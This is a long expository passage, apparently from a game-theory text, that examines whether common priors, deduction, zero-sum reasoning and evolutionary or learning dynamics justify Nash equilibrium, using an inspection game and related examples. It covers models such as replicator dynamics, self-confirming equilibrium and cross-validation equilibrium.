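| | Bob violates | Bob complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | w | x |
| **Ann does not inspect** | y | z |

If both players are always rational, four conditions hold:

- When Ann inspects, she gives a violation a probability of at least 1/5, so x ≤ 4w.
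- When she doesn't inspect, she gives it at most 1/5, so 4y ≤ z.
- When Bob violates, he gives an inspection a probability of at most 1/4, so 3w ≤ y.
- When he complies, he gives it at least 1/4, so z ≤ 3x.

Together these give z ≤ 3x ≤ 12w ≤ 4y ≤ z. The chain begins and ends with z, so all its terms are equal. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the only possible prior is the one given earlier for this game, with w = 1/20, x = 4/20, y = 3/20 and z = 12/20. Under this prior, Ann's conjecture is always 1/5 and Bob's is always 1/4, and each can be certain of the other's. In this game, a common prior and common belief in rationality are enough to produce the equilibrium.

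Why, then, should the players have a common prior? Aumann acknowledges that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach, which lets each person have their own probabilities. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rational people can start from different priors, and that the arguments for ruling this out are weak.

Faruk Gul published a deeper objection in 1998, which also appears in Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. The prior is supposed to describe what the players would have believed before they learned anything, including their own choices, but there may never have been such a time. Some situations do have an earlier stage at which everyone has the same information. For example, bidders for an oil field may know how the samples will be taken before any of them receives a result. But in most games, the theorist starts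 with the players' present beliefs and constructs a set of possible situations to represent them, including some that every player knows to be false.

Aumann's defence depends on imagining that Ann has the same information as Bob. But Bob doesn't know what Ann has chosen or what she believes, so to have exactly his information, she would have to not know her own choice or beliefs. It is therefore hard to say what it would mean for her to agree with him.

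This objection seems strong when there was no earlier stage, but it doesn't undermine the common prior assumption when there was one. If Ann and Bob studied the same inspection records before taking up their roles, a common prior is a reasonable approximation, and it rests on their shared history, as a convention does.

Dekel and Gul are dissatisfied with the epistemic justifications of Nash equilibrium. With two players, they doubt that the conjectures will be mutual belief. With more than two, they have serious doubts about combining a common prior with common belief in the conjectures, and they think it is no worse to assume directly that each player regards the others' choices as independent. They say that models of learning and evolution may provide a better foundation.

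### What people expect and what they do

The experiments on talk recorded choices but did not ask the players what they expected. Other experiments do ask, usually paying subjects more when the probabilities they state are closer to what the opponent does. Researchers can then distinguish two ways play can depart from equilibrium. If Ann says that a violation is 10 per cent likely when 40 per cent of the Bobs she might meet will violate, her belief is inaccurate. If she correctly says 40 per cent and then doesn't inspect, her belief is accurate but she does not best-respond to it.

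Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002) had pairs of subjects play a game 60 times and state their beliefs before each round. The game, like the inspection game, had two strategies per player and only a mixed equilibrium. Subjects best-responded to their stated beliefs about three-quarters of the time, but those beliefs often differed greatly from the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. This doesn't prove that the beliefs were wrong, since an opponent can change how they play, but it shows that subjects didn't form their beliefs from those frequencies alone.

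Subjects did worse in one-shot games with more strategies. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 games with three strategies per player and no feedback between games. On average, subjects failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing a strategy. Pedro Rey-Biel (2009) found that subjects best-responded more often, about two-thirds of the time, in ten games that each had a single equilibrium in pure strategies.

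Despoina Alempaki and colleagues (2022) tried to help subjects think strategically in eight games by having them rate the possible pairs of payoffs and state their beliefs before choosing a strategy. Just over half of the choices were best responses to the stated beliefs. Allowing for subjects who cared about the other player's payoff raised the figure only slightly.

Some of these failures may come from how beliefs are measured. A subject may form a belief only when the experimenter asks for one, and choose a strategy on some other basis. But if the results are even roughly right, they cast doubt on the rationality premise of Theorem A as well as the accuracy premise. The theorem requires each player to be certain that the other best-responds, and someone who had read these studies would not be certain that a stranger does.

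The experiments test the accuracy premise less directly, because experimenters ask subjects what they expect the opponent to do, whereas Theorem A requires each player to be right about what the opponent expects. An experimenter testing that requirement would also have to ask subjects to predict each other's stated beliefs.

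## Whether rational players can deduce the equilibrium

Conversation, statistics, conventions and shared information can make players' beliefs about each other accurate, but strangers in a one-shot game may have none of these. An older argument holds that they can still predict each other by reason alone. If there is only one rational way to play a game, Ann can work out what Bob will do without any evidence about him, and he can do the same for her.

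### The unique-recommendation argument

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested this line of reasoning in 1944, and Nash used it in his doctoral thesis. As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains, it is indirect. The theorist assumes that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists, then asks what such a theory could recommend. For two players, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Uniqueness:* rationality recommends exactly one strategy, pure or mixed, to each player.
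2. *Transparency:* both players can work out both recommendations.
3. *Compliance:* both players follow their recommendations, and each believes that the other will.
4. Ann therefore predicts Bob's strategy correctly. Since she is rational, her own strategy must be a best response to it. The same holds for Bob.
5. The two recommendations are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, starts from common belief in rationality and in every theorem about the game. He derives from these premises that Bob can deduce anything Ann can deduce from them, a property the economist Michael Bacharach called the "transparency of reason".

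If the argument worked, it would also supply the accurate beliefs that Theorem A requires, because Ann could work out Bob's conjecture by the same reasoning he used to form it. The steps are valid, so the question is whether the premises are true. Transparency is a demanding assumption for real people, as the experiments on depth of reasoning showed, but it is a natural idealisation. Uniqueness is harder to defend because it isn't an assumption about the players' abilities. Nash simply adopted the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique". Sugden points out that the argument shows only that a unique solution must be an equilibrium, not that a game with only one equilibrium has a unique solution.

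Van Damme shows what happens when the theory may recommend several strategies to each player instead of a unique one. Ann can rule out the strategies it doesn't recommend to Bob, but she can't predict which of the others he will choose. The strategies recommended to her then need only pass the "for some" test, and the largest sets that pass it are the rationalizable strategies. The step from rationalizability to equilibrium therefore depends on uniqueness.

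### Does reason select one strategy?

In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argues that rationality alone does not guarantee equilibrium play. He considers a choice rational if an internally consistent set of beliefs can justify it, even if the choice turns out badly. In his example, the only equilibrium has both players using their second strategy and getting 3 each. Their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because a cycle of beliefs like the one in Myerson's game can justify them. If both players keep to those two strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, so both would prefer to rule out their equilibrium strategies if they could.

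Bernheim accepts that people sometimes expect an equilibrium, for example after agreeing on one. But a player may instead expect her opponent to try to outsmart her, and Bernheim thinks which of these she expects is a matter of psychology. He says the same of any rule for choosing among equilibria. Even if it always produced a single answer, people would follow it only if they already found that answer salient.

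Wanting a theory of rational choice to give a definite answer is no evidence that there is one. Sugden compares this demand to the assumption in decision theory that a rational person can rank any two options. Many games have several equilibria, and in their coordination game Rowena and Colin would have to select one of three by reason. *Rationality and Indeterminacy* interprets the many attempts to refine Nash equilibrium as a response to this problem. Van Damme surveys those attempts and finds that their requirements can easily conflict.

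The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different attempt to deduce the equilibrium, published by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen in 1996. Ann imagines herself in her own position and in Bob's, chooses rationally in each, and assumes that Bob would choose as she does in his place. Her choice and her prediction of his then form an equilibrium. But assuming that Bob would choose as she does is close to assuming uniqueness. Isaac Levi raised another objection in 1997. To simulate Bob, Ann must predict her own choice from his point of view, but if she can already predict her choice, she has nothing left to deliberate about.

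The philosopher Mathias Risse argued in 2000 that players may even have reason to keep an agreement that is not an equilibrium. The encyclopedia gives his example, a version of chicken. If Rowena and Colin both yield, they get 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other 2. If both dare, they get nothing. Suppose they have agreed that both will yield. Each would gain by daring alone, but each may realise that the other is tempted too, and yielding guarantees at least 2.

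Yielding is a best response for Rowena only if she thinks the probability that Colin will yield is at most 2/3. She therefore keeps the agreement to yield because she doubts that Colin will keep it. Real people can have such doubts, so the example counts against the claim that only equilibrium agreements can survive. It does not refute the unique-recommendation argument, because in that argument each player is certain what the other will do.

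### Where deduction works

In some games, common belief in rationality leaves each player with a single strategy, so there is no need to assume uniqueness. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player only needs to be rational. In the guessing game from the experiments, repeated deletion leaves only the number 1. Players who can reason far enough, and who believe the same of each other, can deduce the equilibrium of such a game.

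Hu and Kaneko try to extend deduction to more games with the "for all" test, which requires each of a player's possible decisions to be a best response to every possible decision of the other player. Their result depends on a property that Nash defined in 1951. A game's equilibria are *interchangeable* if, whenever (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria, (a, b′) is one too. A game is *solvable* if it has at least one equilibrium and its equilibria are interchangeable. Hu and Kaneko consider only pure strategies and prove that, in a solvable game, the largest sets that pass the test contain exactly the players' equilibrium strategies.

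The proof uses the fact that two sets pass the test exactly when every combination of a strategy from Ann's set and a strategy from Bob's is an equilibrium. If the equilibria are interchangeable, the sets of all equilibrium strategies have this property, and no larger sets can. A player in such a game doesn't need to know which equilibrium the other has in mind, because any combination of their equilibrium strategies is an equilibrium.

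Rowena and Colin's coordination game is not solvable, because (C, c) and (D, d) are equilibria but (C, d) is not. The sets {C} and {c} pass the test, and so do {D} and {d}, and the test does not favor either pair. Hu and Kaneko therefore allow the players extra information that points to a particular equilibrium, such as a norm or the fact that both prefer it.

Even a norm that recommends a single equilibrium can be ambiguous. In one game, each player has three strategies, and six of the nine cells are equilibria that pay both players 1, while the other three pay nothing. Each equilibrium belongs to two pairs of sets that pass the test, so the players may know which equilibrium the norm recommends and still disagree about which other strategies are acceptable. In practice, they could avoid the difficulty by playing the recommended equilibrium.

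The theorem shows what the "for all" test implies, but it gives a rational player no reason to use the test, since choices that fail it can still be consistent with common belief in rationality. Hu and Kaneko's result identifies the games in which players who expect to find an answer by reasoning alone can do so, but it doesn't establish that they should expect this.

### Zero-sum games and maximin play

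The case for deduction is stronger in zero-sum games. Suppose Ann's payoffs are the same as before, but Bob now wants only to harm her, so his payoff is always the negative of hers.

| | Bob violates | Bob complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann does not inspect** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Ann inspects with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p − 3 if Bob violates and −p if he complies. The lower of the two is highest at p = 3/5, where both are −0.6. This is her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. It guarantees her an expected payoff of −0.6 whatever Bob does, even if he knows p.

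Bob can hold her expected payoff to at most −0.6 by violating with probability 1/5. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee in any finite zero-sum game equals the least to which the other can hold them. A pair of maximin strategies is therefore an equilibrium.

Several equilibria cause no coordination problem in a zero-sum game, because they are always interchangeable. Let u be Ann's expected payoff and let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be equilibria. Then

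u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b).

The first and third steps hold because a and a′ are Ann's best responses to b and b′. The second and fourth hold because b′ and b are Bob's best responses to a′ and a, so they make Ann's payoff as low as possible. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore a is as good for Ann against b′ as a′ is, and b′ is as good for Bob against a as b is, which makes (a, b′) an equilibrium too.

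A player can use maximin without any belief about the opponent, so she doesn't need an accurate one. But maximin guarantees her a minimum expected payoff, and it may not be the best response to what she believes, a doubt Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1956. If Ann thinks Bob is naive and violates half the time, she expects 0 from always inspecting, which is better than the −0.6 that maximin guarantees. Maximin makes sense if she has no idea what Bob will do or doesn't trust her guess, but if she is confident in it, she has reason to always inspect.

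Security and equilibrium also lead to different strategies when the game is not zero-sum. In the original inspection game, Ann can still guarantee −0.6 by inspecting with probability 3/5. She expects the same payoff in equilibrium, where she inspects with probability 1/4, but inspecting that rarely would give her −2 if Bob violated for certain. Bob can guarantee his equilibrium payoff of 0 by always complying. Each player can therefore secure their equilibrium payoff without predicting what the other will do. But these cautious strategies are not an equilibrium, because if Ann knew that Bob would comply, she would stop inspecting.

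### Plausible strategies

Brandl and Brandt offer a justification of equilibrium in zero-sum games that doesn't depend on security. They place two conditions on "plausible" strategies. *Rationality* requires that a single belief support all of a player's plausible strategies, and *inheritance* requires that those strategies stay plausible when we discard implausible ones.

The zero-sum inspection game illustrates what inheritance excludes. Suppose a theorist calls a strategy plausible if it is a best response to the belief that the opponent's options are equally likely. Ann then inspects, because she expects 0 from inspecting and −1.5 from not inspecting. Bob violates, because he expects 1 from violating and 0.5 from complying. This rule satisfies rationality but not inheritance. If we discard Ann's implausible option of not inspecting, Bob's best choice is to comply, because violating was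 better only when Ann might not inspect.

Together, the conditions lead to equilibrium in three steps:

1. Discard only Bob's implausible strategies. By inheritance, Ann's plausible strategies remain plausible. By rationality, there is a belief q about Bob's plausible strategies that makes all of hers best responses.
2. Discard only Ann's implausible strategies instead. In the same way, there is a belief p about her plausible strategies that makes all of Bob's plausible strategies best responses.
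3. Every strategy with positive probability in p is therefore a best response to q, and every strategy with positive probability in q is a best response to p. So p and q form an equilibrium.

This holds in any two-player game. For almost all payoffs, the best responses to an equilibrium are exactly the strategies played with positive probability in it, so these are also the plausible strategies. Almost every zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, and in those games the two conditions have exactly one solution.

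In Rowena and Colin's coordination game, three sets of plausible strategies satisfy the conditions. If only C and c are plausible, each is the best response to the other, and each stays plausible when we discard D, d or both. The same is true of D and d. All four strategies can also be plausible together, because both of a player's strategies are best responses if that player believes the other will play C (or c) with probability 1/3. The conditions exclude a mismatch such as C and d, because d stops being plausible once we discard D. They don't determine which matching pair to expect, and Brandl and Brandt regard that as a matter of convention.

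In some games the conditions conflict even though there is only one equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt give an example with four rows and three columns. Without row 4, repeated deletion leaves only row 1 and column 1. Without row 3, it leaves only row 2 and column 2. If we discard both rows 3 and 4, inheritance requires columns 1 and 2 to be plausible together. But no belief about rows 1 and 2 makes both columns best responses, because whenever the two columns are equally good, column 3 is better.

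Because the conditions do not fix the probabilities, they are only a partial answer to Ellsberg. If Ann believes that Bob is naive, she may abandon the probability of 3/5 and always inspect, because inspecting is plausible. But the conditions do not allow her to exploit him with a strategy that has probability 0 in equilibrium.

### Consistency across games

In an earlier paper, Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, derive the exact equilibrium probabilities from conditions on how play in different games should be related. They consider rules that assign one or more combinations of strategies to every finite game, and impose three conditions:

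- *Consequentialism:* duplicate strategies make no real difference. If Ann can inspect in a red van or a blue one, and the colour affects nobody's payoff, she may divide the probability of inspecting between them in any way. Removing one of the vans changes nothing else.
- *Consistency:* if the players may use the same strategies in each of two games, they may also use them when a coin toss after their choices decides which game they are playing.
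- *Rationality:* if one pure strategy is better for a player than every other, whatever the opponents do, the player gives it positive probability.

The only rule that meets all three conditions assigns to each game all of its Nash equilibria. This supports equilibrium as a general standard but counts against the idea that a theory should select a single equilibrium. In the coordination game, the rule must allow all three equilibria, so a theory that always selected one of them would violate at least one of the conditions. The theorem does not explain how two people in a single game come to expect the same equilibrium.

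Bastianello and Ismail (2022), in *Rationality and correctness in n-player games*, replace the requirement that players know a particular pair of conjectures with a "mutual assumption of rationality and correctness", which they consider closer in spirit to mutual belief in rationality. They prove that this assumption holds in every two-person zero-sum game, but not in general in games with n players. If they are right, correctness doesn't always come with rationality, and zero-sum games are a poor guide to other games in this respect.

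### The indifference problem

It is unclear why anyone would play a mixed equilibrium, even if it is the game's only one. In the original inspection game, the unique-recommendation argument implies that Ann must inspect with probability 1/4. But at the equilibrium she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and no belief would make mixing the two better than both. Sugden concludes that treating such a mixture as uniquely rational leads to a contradiction, because expected utility theory can never require it.

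If Ann draws a card to decide whether to inspect, she has no reason to follow the result, because she expects the same payoff from inspecting as from staying away.

One reply adopts the belief reading, on which 1/4 is Bob's conjecture about Ann, and assumes that reason allows each player exactly one conjecture and that both players can work out what the two conjectures are. Each is then right about the other's conjecture. If they also believe each other to be rational, Theorem A implies that the conjectures are 1/5 and 1/4. This removes the contradiction, since a conjecture doesn't have to be better for Bob than the alternatives.

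But the reply still depends on there being only one rational conjecture. The previous section showed that a common prior and common belief in rationality lead to exactly these numbers in the inspection game. Sugden objects to Aumann's use of a common prior to reach such conclusions. Aumann supposes that each player receives information that leads to their choice. At the equilibrium, however, Ann is indifferent, so whatever leads her to inspect must be something like a psychological impulse. Both players would have to believe that this impulse has a probability of exactly 1/4. Sugden calls it "an astounding result" that pure deduction could establish what people must believe about a psychological mechanism.

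Sugden accepts that the conclusion follows but takes it as a reason to doubt the premises. If rational players don't have to believe this about Ann's impulses, they don't have to satisfy both common belief in rationality and a common prior. Sugden responds to Aumann's defence of the common prior by arguing that the same evidence may leave several conjectures equally reasonable. He thinks that assuming the evidence always determines a single conjecture is as much an act of faith as assuming that every game has a unique solution.

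The other reply uses Harsanyi's 1973 model of changing moods, in which the players almost always have a strict preference. Suppose Ann's mood adds an amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to her payoff from inspecting, with every value in that range equally likely, and Bob's mood does the same to his payoff from violating. In equilibrium, Ann inspects when her mood adds more than about 0.047, and Bob violates when his adds more than about 0.062. An observer who cannot see their moods would therefore expect Ann to inspect with probability 0.265 and Bob to violate with probability 0.191. If the moods range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.252 and 0.199, close to 1/4 and 1/5.

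Sugden objects that this avoids the problem only by denying that the original table gives the true payoffs. His objection matters for a theory meant to cover every possible game, but it is weak in practice, because an inspector's payoffs vary slightly from morning to morning and the table was always an approximation.

Harsanyi's model explains why Ann and Bob would act as the equilibrium predicts if each already expected the other to do so, but not where those expectations come from. If Ann is certain that Bob will comply, inspecting lowers her payoff by 1, and no mood in this range can make up for that. If Bob is certain that she won't inspect, he violates in every mood. The cycle of beliefs that made every choice in the inspection game rationalizable is therefore still possible, and the players can't deduce from their rationality that Ann's moods should lead her to inspect 26.5 per cent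 of the time and Bob's should lead him to violate 19.1 per cent of the time.

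## Nash equilibrium as a resting point of repeated adaptation

People who can't deduce what others will do may still learn it from experience. Nash called this idea "mass action" in a part of his 1950 thesis that he never published, and few game theorists knew of it until the 1990s. The economist Jörgen Weibull explained it at a seminar marking Nash's Nobel prize. The seminar was published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

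### Mass action

Nash imagined a large population of people for each role in the game. In the inspection game there might be a thousand inspectors and a thousand firms, paired at random every day. They don't need to know the structure of the game or reason about each other. They only gather evidence about how well each of their own strategies pays. Nash's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a stable share of each population uses each pure strategy.
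2. People meet at random and don't collude, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their shares.
3. A strategy's average return is therefore its expected payoff against a mixed strategy with those shares as its probabilities.
4. With experience, people learn these averages and use only the strategies that pay best.
5. Every strategy in use is then a best response to the shares in the other population, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

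In the inspection game, a quarter of the inspectors inspect and a fifth of the firms violate. Each person can make a definite choice, so nobody has to randomize. The equilibrium probabilities are actual frequencies, whereas Theorem A is consistent with all thousand inspectors inspecting on the same day.

Step 2 also gives a reason to treat the players' choices as independent. Aumann and Brandenburger derived this independence from a common prior in games with three or more players. Matt believed that Rowena's and Colin's choices would match three times out of four. If he met a random Rowena and a random Colin every day, from populations split evenly between heads and tails, he would learn that their choices match only half the time.

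The weak point is step 1, because Nash did not show that the shares become stable. He showed only that the shares form an equilibrium if they are stable and people have learned what pays.

### What adaptation requires

The two justifications of equilibrium make very different demands.

| | Beliefs (Theorem A) | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of plays** | One is enough | Many plays of the same game |
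| **Payoffs** | Each player is sure of both players' payoffs | Each player finds out what their own strategies earn |
| **The opponent's rationality** | Each player believes in it | No belief needed |
| **Accuracy** | Each player is right about the other's conjecture | Past play is a good guide because behaviour changes slowly |
| **Influence on future opponents** | Does not arise | Too small to matter |

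The last assumption is needed because the equilibrium is that of a single play of the game. If Ann faced the same firm every week, she might inspect at a loss today to deter a violation next week. Random matching in a large population removes this motive, since she is unlikely to meet the same firm again soon. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) considers the assumption reasonable for small individual players and short-lived governments. It is less plausible for a national tax authority, whose policy every taxpayer can observe.

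### Two rules of adjustment

Under best-response adjustment, people switch to whatever is best against the other population's current behaviour. In the crudest version everyone switches at once, so play repeats the inspection game's cycle of best responses every four periods. Inspections and violations each occur in two of the four periods, so even their long-run averages are 1/2, far from the equilibrium frequencies of 1/4 and 1/5.

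In the gradual version, only a small fraction of each population reconsiders at any moment. Let x be the share of inspectors who inspect, y the share of firms that violate, and x′ and y′ their rates of change. Then x′ = 1 − x when y is above 1/5, because everyone who reconsiders chooses to inspect, and x′ = −x when y is below 1/5. For firms, y′ = 1 − y when x is below 1/4, and y′ = −y when x is above it. Play now spirals in towards the equilibrium. If it starts with a quarter of inspectors inspecting and 40 per cent of firms violating, violations fall and then recover, but only to about 23 per cent at their next peak.

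The replicator dynamic requires less of people. Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so above-average strategies spread and below-average ones decline. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of natural selection, in which a strategy's payoff is its number of surviving offspring, who inherit the strategy. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* notes that the same equation describes the average effect of several kinds of human learning, including copying more successful people and repeating actions that have paid well. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys both rules and many others.

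### Circling the equilibrium

Inspecting earns 2y − 1 and not inspecting earns −3y, so the inspectors' average payoff is x(2y − 1) + (1 − x)(−3y). The payoff from inspecting minus this average is (1 − x)(5y − 1), which is the growth rate of the share x. Multiplying it by x gives the first equation below, and the same calculation for the firms gives the second.

x′ = x(1 − x)(5y − 1)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 4x)

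Both rates are zero at x = 1/4 and y = 1/5, so the equilibrium is a rest point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. But play that starts elsewhere, with all four strategies in use, never gets there. To see why, consider the quantity

V = ln x + 3 ln(1 − x) + ln y + 4 ln(1 − y).

The two terms in x together change at the rate (1 − x)(5y − 1) − 3x(5y − 1) = (1 − 4x)(5y − 1). The two terms in y together change at the rate (1 − y)(1 − 4x) − 4y(1 − 4x) = (1 − 4x)(1 − 5y). These rates sum to zero, so V stays constant. V is highest at the equilibrium and falls in every direction away from it, so the states that share any given lower value of V form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and play follows that loop forever.

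For example, suppose half of the inspectors inspect and a fifth of the firms violate. Violations fall because there are many inspections, and inspections then fall because there are few violations. Violations later rise again, followed by inspections. Over the cycle, the inspection rate ranges from about 8 to 50 per cent and the violation rate from about 6 to 42 per cent.

The averages over a full cycle match the equilibrium. The quantity ln x − ln(1 − x) changes at the rate 5y − 1. It returns to its starting value after each cycle, so 5y − 1 must average zero and the violation rate y must average 1/5. The same argument for the firms gives an average inspection rate of 1/4. The average payoffs also equal the equilibrium payoffs of −0.6 and 0. Someone who saw only the totals over many years might conclude that the populations were in equilibrium, although they would rarely be close to it.

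An inspector who noticed the cycle could profit from it by inspecting only when violations were above 1/5. The loops therefore last only if people copy success without looking for patterns. They also depend on the exact rule by which the shares adjust. If the shares move in discrete steps along the direction the equations give, each step lands outside the loop, and play spirals away from the equilibrium.

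### Which rest points are equilibria

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamic. In equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, which is therefore the average, so their shares of the population stay constant. Unused strategies stay unused because there is nobody to copy.

Some rest points of imitation are not equilibria, because players cannot copy an action that nobody in their population takes. If no inspector inspects and no firm violates, a firm would gain by violating, but imitation alone will never lead one to do so. In the inspection game, all four states in which the inspectors all act alike and the firms all act alike are rest points, but none is an equilibrium.

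Weibull distinguishes imitation from what he calls innovative adaptation, in which people can also take up strategies that nobody is using. Under innovative adaptation, if some strategies do better than average, at least one of them must gain users. A state that isn't an equilibrium always has a strategy that does better than average, so it can't be a rest point. Gradual best-response adjustment is innovative, and so is the rule from Nash's 1951 existence proof, if we read it as a process of adjustment.

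Imitation also leads to equilibrium if we consider only stable rest points, meaning those where play stays close after any sufficiently small disturbance. If a rest point is not an equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more than the average there. If a few people try that strategy, it keeps earning more than the average as long as play stays near the rest point, so its share grows until play has moved away, which makes the rest point unstable. Weibull, in his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, states this result for a broad class of imitative rules. He adds that if every strategy is in use at the start and play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

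The converse is false, as Rowena and Colin's coordination game shows. The Rowenas do better choosing C when more than a third of the Colins choose c, and the Colins do better choosing c when more than a third of the Rowenas choose C. If both shares start above a third, they rise to 1, and if both start below a third, they fall to 0. The mixed equilibrium, where both shares are exactly a third, is a rest point, but if both shares rise or fall slightly, play moves to one of the other two equilibria.

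Those two equilibria are strict: each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. A strict equilibrium attracts all nearby play because, when almost everyone already follows it, its strategies earn more than any alternative, so their shares grow until the alternatives disappear. Rowena and Colin couldn't deduce which equilibrium to expect, but in a population that adapts over time, past play determines it.

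A mixed equilibrium is never strict, but play that starts nearby can still converge to it if everyone belongs to a single population. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* illustrates this with the hawk–dove game, a version of chicken. Two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0. Doves do better when more than half the population are hawks, and hawks do better when fewer than half are, so the population settles at half and half. If members of one population meet only members of another, however, the even split is unstable. A small surplus of hawks in one population favours doves in the other, which favours still more hawks in the first, until one population is all hawks and the other all doves.

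Sexual reproduction complicates the biological case because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. A population can therefore come to rest away from a Nash equilibrium even when every strategy is present. Peter Hammerstein and Reinhard Selten compare such a population to a streetcar, which may wait a long time at a temporary stop. In their model, a new mutation eventually moves the population on from any such resting point, and it can stay permanently only at a Nash equilibrium.

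### Beliefs that play never tests

Nash assumed that people learn what all their strategies would earn. In a game with several moves this may be impossible, because players see how others behave only in situations that actually arise. In *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine proposed a concept that takes this limit into account. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

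*Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) discusses a three-player game in which Rowena and Colin are business partners. Rowena first decides whether to continue or quit, and if she continues, Colin makes the same decision. If either quits, Matt chooses left or right without knowing which of them quit. Payoffs are listed in the order Rowena, Colin, Matt.

- Rowena quits, and Matt chooses:
  - left: 0, 0, 0
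  - right: 3, 0, 1
- Rowena continues, and Colin chooses:
  - to quit, and Matt chooses:
    - left: 0, 3, 1
    - right: 0, 0, 0
  - to continue: 1, 1, 2

Suppose Rowena believes that Matt would go left, and Colin believes that Matt would go right. Each expects to get 0 by quitting, so both continue and get 1. At least one of them is wrong about Matt, but he never has to choose, so they can play the game every day without discovering the mistake.

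No Nash equilibrium produces this outcome. Let r be the probability that Matt would go right. Rowena is willing to continue only if 3r is at most 1, so r must be at most 1/3. Colin is willing only if 3(1 − r) is at most 1, so r must be at least 2/3. Matt benefits when Rowena and Colin disagree about r, because he gets his highest payoff when both continue. Joseph Greenberg pointed out in 2000 that Matt would therefore refuse to say what he would do.

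The example needs a third player because the other two must disagree about what that player would do. With two players, if everyone in the same role has the same beliefs, we can replace what each player would do in situations that never arise with what the other expects. Observed play stays the same, and the new strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But people in the same role may have different beliefs if they see only the results of their own choices. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) call these heterogeneous beliefs in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. For example, some farmers might plant a profitable crop while their neighbours, who wrongly expect it to fail, never try it.

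False beliefs are easier to correct when people act on them. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, a peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes the whole harvest in wartime and 1 unit in peacetime. War and peace are equally likely, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 if he plants, and he does. An adviser sees that the high tax raises 4 and the low tax raises 1, and recommends the high tax every year. The peasant then stops planting and revenue falls to zero, which exposes the mistake.

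The opposite error can last much longer. In another of their examples, two countries usually grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. Economists who study these cases estimate that granting a monopoly is worth 3.3 to a country and the investor together, and refusing is worth nothing. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and the value per country would be 4. But they never refuse at the same time, so the data contain no evidence of this.

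The inspection game has a similar trap if inspectors learn of a violation only by inspecting, perhaps because the damage stays hidden for years. If they all believe that the firms comply, they never inspect. The firms learn that violating is safe, and every firm violates, but the inspectors see nothing that contradicts their belief. Game theorists use the broader term "conjectural equilibrium" for cases like this, in which players best-respond to beliefs that their limited information does not contradict.

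An inspector who knew the firms' payoffs could escape this trap by reasoning that a firm that expects no inspection will violate. Dekel and colleagues study how far such reasoning can correct beliefs that experience leaves untested. In the partnership game, if Matt preferred the same direction whoever quit, Rowena and Colin could both work out what he would do and would have to agree. With the payoffs above, however, he prefers right if Rowena quit and left if Colin did. Each partner can therefore believe that Matt is rational but would blame the other for quitting, so they can continue to disagree.

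The alternative is to experiment. One of the partners would gain by quitting, and a single trial lowers a player's payoff by at most 1. Patient players have more reason to accept this loss, because they can use what they learn for longer. Fudenberg and Levine report that enough experimentation rules out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. But even patient players may keep false beliefs about situations two or more steps away from normal play, because no single experiment reaches those situations.

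### Predictions from noisy data

Players can also remain wrong about behaviour that they observe all the time. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, June 2026) models players who use machine learning to predict each other. Each player's software learns from a noisy sample of how people play, and the players best-respond to its predictions. In equilibrium, these responses reproduce the behaviour from which the samples were drawn.

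The software also chooses how detailed its predictive model should be. A more detailed model can capture more of the real differences between situations, but it averages out less noise, so it may also fit noise. The software picks the level of detail with the lowest expected error on new data. This rule is a stylised version of cross-validation, which many machine-learning tools use.

Their simplest example could describe two market traders, Rowena and Colin, who decide each morning whether to open their stalls. Wet and dry days are equally likely, and both traders know the weather when they decide. Opening costs 1 and earns 4/3 if the day is dry and the other trader also opens, and nothing otherwise. A trader should open on a dry day only if the other will open with probability at least 3/4. Dry days have three Nash equilibria: both traders stay at home, both open, or each opens with probability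 3/4.

Now suppose that each trader's software has one figure for how often the other opens on wet days and one for dry days. Each figure is too high or too low by 0.6, with equal probability. The model then has an equilibrium in which each trader opens on a quarter of dry days, which is none of the three Nash probabilities:

- If the errors have opposite signs, they create a large false difference between wet and dry days or hide the real one. The software then does better to pool the two figures. It predicts that the other trader opens on an eighth of all days, so its user stays at home.
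- If both figures are too low, the software keeps them separate, and its user again stays at home.
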